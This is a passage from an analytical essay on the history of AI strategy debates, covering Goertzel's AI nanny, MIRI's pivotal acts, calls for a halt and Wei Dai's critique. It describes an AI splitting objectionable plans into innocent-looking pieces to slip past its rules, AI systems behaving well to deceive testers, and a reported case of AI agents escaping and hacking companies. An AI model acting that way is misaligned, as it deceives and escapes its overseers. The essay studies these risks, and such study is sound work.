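Kenzi Amodei, whose objections appear in *Superintelligence 27*, doubted Bostrom's judgment that waiting was fairly safe. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars, yet nobody has seen a sign of another civilisation. At least one step between a lifeless star and a civilisation that spreads visibly through space must therefore be one that almost nothing gets past. Writers call this the Great Filter. It may lie in the past, perhaps at the origin of life, but if it lies ahead, it is likely to stop humanity too.

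Amodei argued that a hostile superintelligence was unlikely to be this obstacle. An AI that killed its makers and then spread through space to pursue its own goals would be as visible as its makers would have been. The obstacle would therefore have to be something else that usually strikes before a civilisation builds superintelligence. By this argument, AI is less worrying than Bostrom thought, and the other risks, especially those nobody has yet imagined, are more worrying.

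One of several replies from readers of the post was that an AI might destroy a civilisation and then not spread into space. One reader also thought that the known risks, even combined, did not look nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation, which was a reason to think that the filter was in the past. This second reply is somewhat persuasive, but it hardly addresses unknown risks, which were Amodei's main concern.

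Even if the filter lies ahead, it gives only limited support for hurrying to build AI. A Friendly AI that helped its makers settle the galaxy would also be visible, and nobody has seen one either. If many civilisations reached humanity's stage and some rushed to build AI, rushing does not seem to have saved them. The argument is a good reason to be less confident about the 0.1% figure, but it does not provide a better estimate.

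### Faster computers and copied brains

Bostrom agreed with Yudkowsky that faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad, since it would make brute-force methods easier and help small projects that might care less about safety. This complicates the case for waiting, because computers would keep improving in the meantime. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* also suggests slowing hardware progress, but acknowledges that chip makers have strong reasons to speed it up.

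Bostrom also returned to uploading, the exception he had made in 2002, now calling it whole brain emulation. Copied humans might have human values and be easier to understand than an AI. But research on copying brains might first produce an AI loosely modelled on the brain, which he considered unsafe. If the copies did come first, somebody might still build an AI afterwards, so humanity would face two dangerous steps instead of one. He thought emulation was more attractive to people who were pessimistic about controlling AI by other means, but he made no firm recommendation.

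Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, complained that Bostrom's book offered little insight into which technologies society should speed up or slow down, or how to do it. The complaint is a little harsh, since one chapter does rank superintelligence ahead of nanotechnology. But it is fair about the means, because Bostrom made the choice of order clearer without showing that anyone could carry it out.

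### An AI nanny

Two other proposals offered a way to avoid the choice between hurrying and waiting. In both, people would build a limited AI early and use it to keep the world safe while they worked on the harder problem. If that succeeded, researchers would have more time without the background risk building up.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed one of these. He found Yudkowsky's plan for a Friendly superintelligence attractive but far beyond current science, and he thought nobody could halt technology either. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel 2011), he therefore suggested a "mildly superhuman" AI that would temporarily protect people from themselves and their technology. It would be about as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance, control a huge number of robots, and prevent anyone from developing technologies that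 threatened its work.

The goals of Goertzel's AI nanny would include strong inhibitions against changing those goals, against quickly making itself more intelligent, and against doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it. It would have to listen to thoughtful people who said that it was misreading its instructions. It would hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel admitted was arbitrary. *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, a later journal article by Goertzel (2012), also considered a version that would prevent the Singularity forever.

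Goertzel compared the nanny to government, which he disliked but thought necessary. He argued that technology lets people do more and more damage with less money and intelligence, while human institutions become less able to watch them. His case also depended on a nanny being significantly easier to build than a Friendly superintelligence, because it would not have to keep its goals intact through repeated self-improvement, which he considered the hardest part of Yudkowsky's plan.

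Most of the critics attacked this premise. According to *Nanny AI*, a wiki entry on the idea, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute argued that a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. When Althaus (2011) shared Goertzel's essay on the forum LessWrong in *LINK*, Vladimir Nesov replied that a nanny seemed even harder to build than a Friendly AI.

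Another commenter there, jimrandomh, saw some merit in the plan and went through the goals in detail. Whether people object to an action depends partly on how it is presented, so a clever AI could get round the rule about majorities by dividing an objectionable plan into innocent-looking pieces. The AI's openness to correction would also let people talk it into something worse. And its interpretation of a word such as "harm" might drift as the world changed, even if it never rewrote its own code. Jimrandomh thought a cap on intelligence made more sense as a short-term safeguard during testing than as a way to run the world for two centuries.

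Richard Kennaway raised the political objection that a temporary AI nanny could become permanent. Britain introduced its present income tax in 1842 as a temporary measure, and Parliament has renewed it every year since. Goertzel saw no reason for a machine to acquire a human love of power, so an AI nanny might keep to a fixed end date better than Parliament has. But that reply assumes that its builders have given it exactly the goals they intended, which the technical critics doubted.

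Goertzel accepted that the nanny would need either more cooperation between governments than existed or one party to impose it without permission. This requirement makes the proposal much less modest than its name suggests. A system that could watch everyone and stop any dangerous project would also have nearly as much power over humanity as the superintelligence it is meant to delay.

### Pivotal acts

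MIRI, as the Singularity Institute was by then called, reached a related plan by different reasoning. In 2010 its researchers had suggested an AI that would do what people would tell it to do if they knew more and thought faster, but by 2017 they considered that too ambitious for a first attempt. In the "Strategic background" section of its fundraising post, MIRI (2017) worked backwards from a good future to what would most plausibly lead to it. It hoped for a minimal aligned AGI, an artificial general intelligence with just enough ability to end the period in which anyone who learned how to build AGI might destroy the world.

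Yudkowsky calls the decisive step a "pivotal act", which in this plan means a large action that stops other people from building such an AI. Curing cancer would not qualify, because somebody could still build a hostile AI the next day. His best-known example, which he did not recommend, is melting all the world's graphics processors, the chips on which AI systems run. He advised choosing the act that required the least of the AI, since a system that only has to do one job should be easier to align than one that has to govern the future well.

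Some readers thought the plan was more reckless than it was. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explains that "minimal" described the AI's capabilities, not the amount of alignment work MIRI recommended. The list of steps described what MIRI's researchers would be least surprised to see in a future that went well. MIRI did not plan to build AGI itself, and its role was to do research that would help whoever did.

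The 2017 plan keeps the first-mover reasoning of Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter, in which a Friendly AI would protect humanity from nanotechnology and nearly every other threat, but the aligned AI's first job is now to protect humanity from other AIs. Help with disease or war could wait until the world was stable.

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher who had earlier worked at MIRI, argued in detail against such planning in a 2022 essay on "pivotal act" intentions. He argued that a laboratory that means to shut down its rivals by force, even without violence, gives them a reason to distrust it and to race. Its own staff would also have reason to worry about what their colleagues might do with so much power. He also thought the usual argument for the plan was mistaken, because although the world may need some decisive change to become safe, it does not follow that one AI laboratory has to bring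 it about. For example, developers could demonstrate the dangers and build monitoring tools, and governments could then make and enforce the rules.

Yudkowsky had little faith in that alternative because he doubted that governments would act competently in time, and their handling of COVID-19 had not reassured him. In *AGI Ruin*, published two months after Critch's essay, he also argued that a weak and therefore safe AI could not do anything decisive enough. A defender of the plan can add that the definition does not specify who performs the act, and that an alliance of governments would alarm people less than a single company would.

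These replies do not answer Critch's first objection, because the harm to trust begins when a laboratory adopts the plan, perhaps years before it has an AI that could carry it out. How much that matters depends on how soon a second dangerous AI would follow the first. If it took only months, legislation might well come too late, but if it took several years, Critch's approach would have a real chance and would avoid giving one group control over everyone else. Wei Dai has criticised MIRI's plan on other grounds, and MIRI has since abandoned it.

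### Influence and resemblance

Yudkowsky's chapter clearly influenced the 2010 paper, which cites it and which he co-wrote. Goertzel proposed his AI nanny explicitly in response to Yudkowsky's views on Friendly AI, though not necessarily to the chapter. The nanny also resembles Yudkowsky's earlier idea of an AI as the operating system of the solar system, as a commenter on Althaus's post noted.

Yudkowsky's influence on Bostrom is harder to measure. In a review essay on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) argued that every big idea in it had appeared at some point in Yudkowsky's writing. The book does draw on Yudkowsky, and Brundage noted one example, its comparison of Einstein with a village idiot. But Bostrom had published his own argument about the order in which technologies should be developed years before Yudkowsky's chapter. Later writers could also learn the argument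 from Bostrom alone. The 2022 paper on AI timelines credits his book for the idea of putting superintelligence first and does not cite Yudkowsky's chapter.

People sometimes connect the AI company DeepMind with this argument because its early slogan, "Solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else," closely resembles Yudkowsky's claim that success with Friendly AI should help to solve nearly any other problem. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's three founders, also spoke at the Singularity Institute's annual conference in 2010, the year they started the company. Peter Thiel, who had given money to the institute, became one of DeepMind's first investors. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded.

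None of this shows that the slogan came from the chapter. The hope that a thinking machine would solve humanity's other problems is much older than either. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The word "Friendly" in Yudkowsky's claim preserves this condition, which DeepMind's slogan omits.

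## Reversal and renewed dispute, 2022 to 2026

In 2022 Yudkowsky still believed that people could in principle build a Friendly AI, but he no longer expected anyone to do it in time. He wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that if a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that really work, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Without it, they have to find those ideas before a deadline and get them right on the first attempt that matters.

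Yudkowsky attributed the deadline to competition, guessing that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. The second constraint exists because researchers can learn from a weak system's mistakes, but not from mistakes that kill them. He thought ordinary science could solve the problem if researchers had a century and unlimited retries.

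He also doubted that success with weak systems would carry over to strong ones. Some failures, such as behaving well to deceive testers, appear only when a system is capable enough. Developers cannot train away a lethal action by waiting for the system to take it and then marking it wrong. He would have accepted an AI that could carry out a pivotal act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thought the field was not on course to achieve even that.

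Yudkowsky still thought that a well-aligned superintelligence would help with nearly everything else, but he gave up the hope that a small group could build one before somebody built a misaligned one. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, part of the book's online supplement, they wrote that it would be "a great tragedy" if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, gave the reason on the podcast Clearer Thinking: almost all the greatest improvements in human welfare came from people applying their intelligence to technology and problems.

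### The call for a halt

In the chapter, Yudkowsky had written that stopping a technology usually requires everyone's cooperation, and that plans requiring it do not work. He still held this view in *AGI Ruin*, where he argued that graphics processors are widely available and algorithms keep improving, so an agreement among the leading developers would only delay the danger unless progress in hardware and software stopped completely everywhere. Nine months later, in *TIME* magazine, he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, with an international agreement strong enough to enforce it.

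MIRI explained the change in its strategy statement of January 2024. It said the research programme it began in 2017 had "largely failed" by 2020. It had long put more hope in a technical fix than in a treaty, because the obstacles to a treaty were so obvious. During 2023 its hope for a technical fix fell further, while politicians and the public took the danger more seriously than it had expected. Yudkowsky's article was *TIME*'s most-visited page for a week, and a US Senate forum opened with a request for each participant's probability of doom. MIRI made policy and communication its main work. If governments would not agree to a moratorium yet, it wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to impose one later.

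MIRI thought efforts to secure a halt were "very unlikely to save us", but considered every other plan it knew of even less likely to work. By December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspended frontier research. In *The Problem* (2025), Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, expected human extinction if anyone built superintelligence with anything like current methods, but thought a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent it.

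The inequality used earlier for Bostrom's argument shows why greater pessimism about AI can justify such a long shot. Suppose AI built now has a 95% chance of ending in disaster, and the background risk is 0.1% a year. A fifty-year halt is then worthwhile if it lowers the AI risk to just under 94.7%. Even with a background risk of 1% a year, which ruled out any fifty-year wait when the AI risk was 30%, the halt only has to lower the AI risk below 91.7%. Now suppose the halt has only one chance in ten of holding, but would cut the AI risk to 50% if it did. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, attempting it raises the overall chance of survival from 5% to about 9%.

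This last figure assumes that a failed halt does no harm, but careful developers might obey the halt while careless ones carried on in secret. For someone who puts the AI risk at 10%, as Ord did, the fifty years would also have to cut that risk nearly in half. People therefore disagree about a halt in large part because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

It may also be possible to begin a halt without everyone. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposed that one leading company stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if its rivals did not follow. In Yudkowsky's terms, the first step is a local strategy. It still needs wide agreement, since the pause ends if nobody joins, but others would be joining a pause already under way. Governments have moved a little in the same direction. At the United Nations in September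 2026, world leaders called for slowing the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical measures.

### Augmentation first

Yudkowsky also changed his mind about intelligence augmentation. In the chapter he suspected that building AI would be easier than making people much smarter, and he saw little point in waiting for augmented humans. According to MIRI's 2024 statement, he and Soares now think people at their present level of ability should not try to align a superintelligence. They would rather have more intelligent humans do it.

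Yudkowsky and Soares gave their reasons in the supplement, in *Why would making humans smarter help?*. They compare AI researchers to alchemists, who sincerely believed they were close to making gold and could not tell real understanding from the feeling of it. In AI, though, they think one mistake could kill everyone. They hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann would notice their own errors and stop expecting clever ideas to work that won't. Such people would also have ordinary human emotions and motives, which nobody knows how to give an AI.

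The plan depends on the halt because augmented researchers might need decades, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect them to win a race against the AI industry. If the halt holds, the chapter's objection that AI might arrive first no longer applies. Yudkowsky and Soares are very uncertain whether augmentation would work, and they admit that a team of geniuses might try to seize power.

MIRI added that enhancing humans, or copying their brains, could bring many of the near-term benefits of aligned AI, including lower existential risk. This is the ordering argument with human augmentation coming before AI. The chapter had accepted that order in principle but doubted anyone could arrange it.

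### Wei Dai's criticism of the original plan

MIRI abandoned its plan to build Friendly AI largely because alignment looked too hard. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Wei Dai gave five arguments that the plan would have been bad even if alignment had proved fairly easy. Dai had been urging Yudkowsky's institute since 2004 to warn people about unsafe AI and explore other routes.

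A Friendly AI meant to reshape the world would need a philosophical account of what makes anything good, and MIRI was developing its own. Wei Dai thought it unwise to build a new and disputed theory into such an AI, especially in a hurry and when most professional philosophers might reject it.

The most damaging reason is that a small team could not have been confident that it had found every safety problem, because some are "illegible", meaning hard to notice or to explain to decision-makers. A careful team would therefore never have launched the AI, which would have made the plan pointless, and a team that launched anyway would have been reckless. Wei Dai compared this with cryptography, where researchers have published security proofs for widely used systems, invited the whole field to attack them, and discovered years later that a proof rested on a false assumption. The team's problem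 was much harder, and because it relied on speed and secrecy, it would have had much less help finding its mistakes.

Wei Dai also objected that success would have given a small group the power to alter or destroy the world, and that most people would not have consented if they had known. Wei Dai further argued that the plan predictably inspired others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the AI race, and left little attention for people who wanted to pause. Wei Dai had instead proposed using cloning or embryo selection to raise more people of von Neumann's ability, and delaying AI until they had grown up.

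A Friendly AI could still help with other risks, but these problems make trying to build one more dangerous. In the earlier notation, hidden problems make *s* larger than the builders can measure, and a race increases it further.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that a plan can be very bad and still be the best available, though he described his reply as about a quarter devil's advocacy. He thought that somebody would eventually build superintelligence, and that any builder would face the first four problems. An international laboratory modelled on CERN, for example, would still rely on unproven philosophy, miss hidden problems and give its leading staff enormous power. He doubted that MIRI's attempt to build an AI had drawn DeepMind's founders into a race, because they probably did not expect MIRI to succeed and they took a very different technical approach. He accepted that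 Yudkowsky may have sped up AI by publicising the danger.

The comparison with alternatives is fair, but it works only if the alternatives are as poor as Byrnes thought. He raised a good objection to augmentation, which is that most geniuses alive today do not work on Friendly AI, and he thought they had done more to advance the unfriendly kind. More geniuses might therefore bring unfriendly AI sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares partly avoid this problem by asking for a halt first, though somebody would still have to keep the new geniuses from working around the halt. Byrnes also answered only half of the fifth reason, because he did not discuss whether MIRI's optimism about building AI had drowned out calls for a pause.

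Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed the history. He had spent several hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about a decade, and said their plan in that time was to make technical progress, build a public research field and help important decision-makers think more clearly. After this exchange, Wei Dai changed the post's description of the plan from taking over the world to building a "world-altering" Friendly AI.

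The evidence suggests each was right about a different period. In a video online by 2011, which another commenter quoted, Yudkowsky said of building a Friendly AI, "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." MIRI's own history describes its main work from about 2006 to 2012 as building communities concerned with existential risk, and from 2013 as mathematical research and support for the wider alignment field. Its 2017 plan was for others to build the AI. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI employee, recalled that its researchers still thought an aligned AI was necessary for a pivotal act, and that they rejected her suggestion of using AI to earn billions of dollars as far too small. Habryka became more persuaded that there had been a real debate, and that augmentation now looked like a much better bet. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky had been tentative about this in the chapter.

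### Who makes the argument now

Wei Dai thought many of these objections applied to the companies now racing to build superintelligence, whose leaders also appeal to its benefits. OpenAI's heads, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, signed the company's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) on 30 November. It credits AI with speeding up science, helping to find treatments for diseases and strengthening defences against cyberattacks, and calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

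In the same statement, they proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that laboratories would have to show adequate safeguards before each step up. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and humans became more capable. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Altman and Brockman warned that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control."

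Yudkowsky's 2006 argument depended on an AI far beyond human ability, because only such an AI could protect everyone from rival AIs. If all AIs were held to a shared limit, none would have that advantage, and safety would depend on people using roughly equal systems for defence. This is closer to the world Hanson expected.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for a "speed limit" on the same day. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that Anthropic had delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These delays are very short compared with the decades in Yudkowsky and Soares's plan.

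Bostrom reopened the question of timing in a 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He adopted the person-affecting perspective, which counts only people already alive, and compared superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. If people have about 40 years left on average, and a superintelligence that defeated ageing would give them about 1,400, building it lengthens their expected lives unless the chance of extinction is above roughly 97%. He did not conclude that people should build it immediately at such odds. Under many of the assumptions he tried, the best course was to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

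On this view, ordinary deaths are the background risk. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, so if AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone, a year's delay must lower that chance to about 49.6% to make up for those deaths. That is a modest requirement while safety research is making progress, but a long halt does far more harm on this view than on one that counts only the survival of humanity.

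Yudkowsky and Soares reject the argument that delay would let people die, because they expect that superintelligence "kills exactly the same people". They recommend medical research, narrow AI tools and the preservation of dying people's brains for later revival. Nobody has yet revived a preserved brain, so preservation is also a gamble, but it doesn't put anyone else at risk.

Other writers have proposed seeking these benefits without superintelligence. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of the research group Forethought, proposes speeding up particular applications of AI, including tools for forecasting, for negotiating and checking agreements, and for defending against specific dangers such as pandemics. This is differential technological development within AI itself. It offers some of what Yudkowsky wanted from a Friendly AI without relying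 entirely on one, though the same general progress also gives attackers better tools.

### The danger of an obedient AI

The scientist Michael Nielsen (2024) argued in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that alignment would not remove this problem, because the basic issue is how much power a superintelligence gives its user or itself. A perfectly obedient superintelligence could do enormous damage for a dictator or a doomsday cult. It could also speed up the discovery of what he calls "recipes for ruin", which are simple, cheap instructions that a small group could follow to cause a catastrophe. He gave easily made antimatter bombs and deadly pathogens as possible examples.

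Some recipes might be harmless if a defence came first, as in Bostrom's argument, but the only defence against others might be to prevent their discovery. Nielsen expected that people would eventually find such recipes under present institutions. He did not offer a detailed proof, and he acknowledged that intuitions about this depend heavily on people's training. He also warned that intelligence augmentation might create new opportunities for misuse.

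His argument is strong against an AI that does what its user wants, because users could misuse it, but weaker against Friendly AI in Yudkowsky's original sense. An AI whose own goals were good for humanity would refuse to help the cult and might stop it. To do this reliably, however, it would need the independence and power that Altman and Brockman now want to limit, and people would have less control if it could overrule its users.

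### Early evidence on other risks

Nobody has built a superintelligence to test, but existing AI systems offer some early evidence about other risks. The clearest comes from computer security.

Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien wrote in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026) that by March 2026 Anthropic had unexpectedly found nation-state-level hacking ability in its Mythos model, and that in April it announced a project to prevent a security crisis. In July, AI agents that had broken loose at OpenAI started hacking other companies. Landymore reported at the start of December that a spate of hacks known or suspected to involve AI had added to fears for critical infrastructure.

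Anthropic's accidental discovery fits Yudkowsky's argument in *AGI Ruin* that methods a system learns for wanted tasks also work for unwanted ones. Defenders can use the same ability to find and fix weaknesses first, and Altman and Brockman count cyber defence among AI's benefits. But these reports do not measure whether defenders or attackers have gained more.

The evidence on pandemics is limited to forecasts. In a study published in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 forecasters with strong records, to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Tests that spring indicated that OpenAI's o3 model already could. The forecasts concern an event far smaller than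 extinction, and they consider one way AI could raise the risk without counting all the ways it might improve vaccines or detection.

The experts thought the risk would fall back to about 0.4% if companies kept the models under their own control and made them resistant to misuse, and if governments required screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Mandatory screening would also obstruct the mail-order DNA route to nanotechnology that Yudkowsky imagined in 2006, and it does not require a Friendly AI or any other AI.
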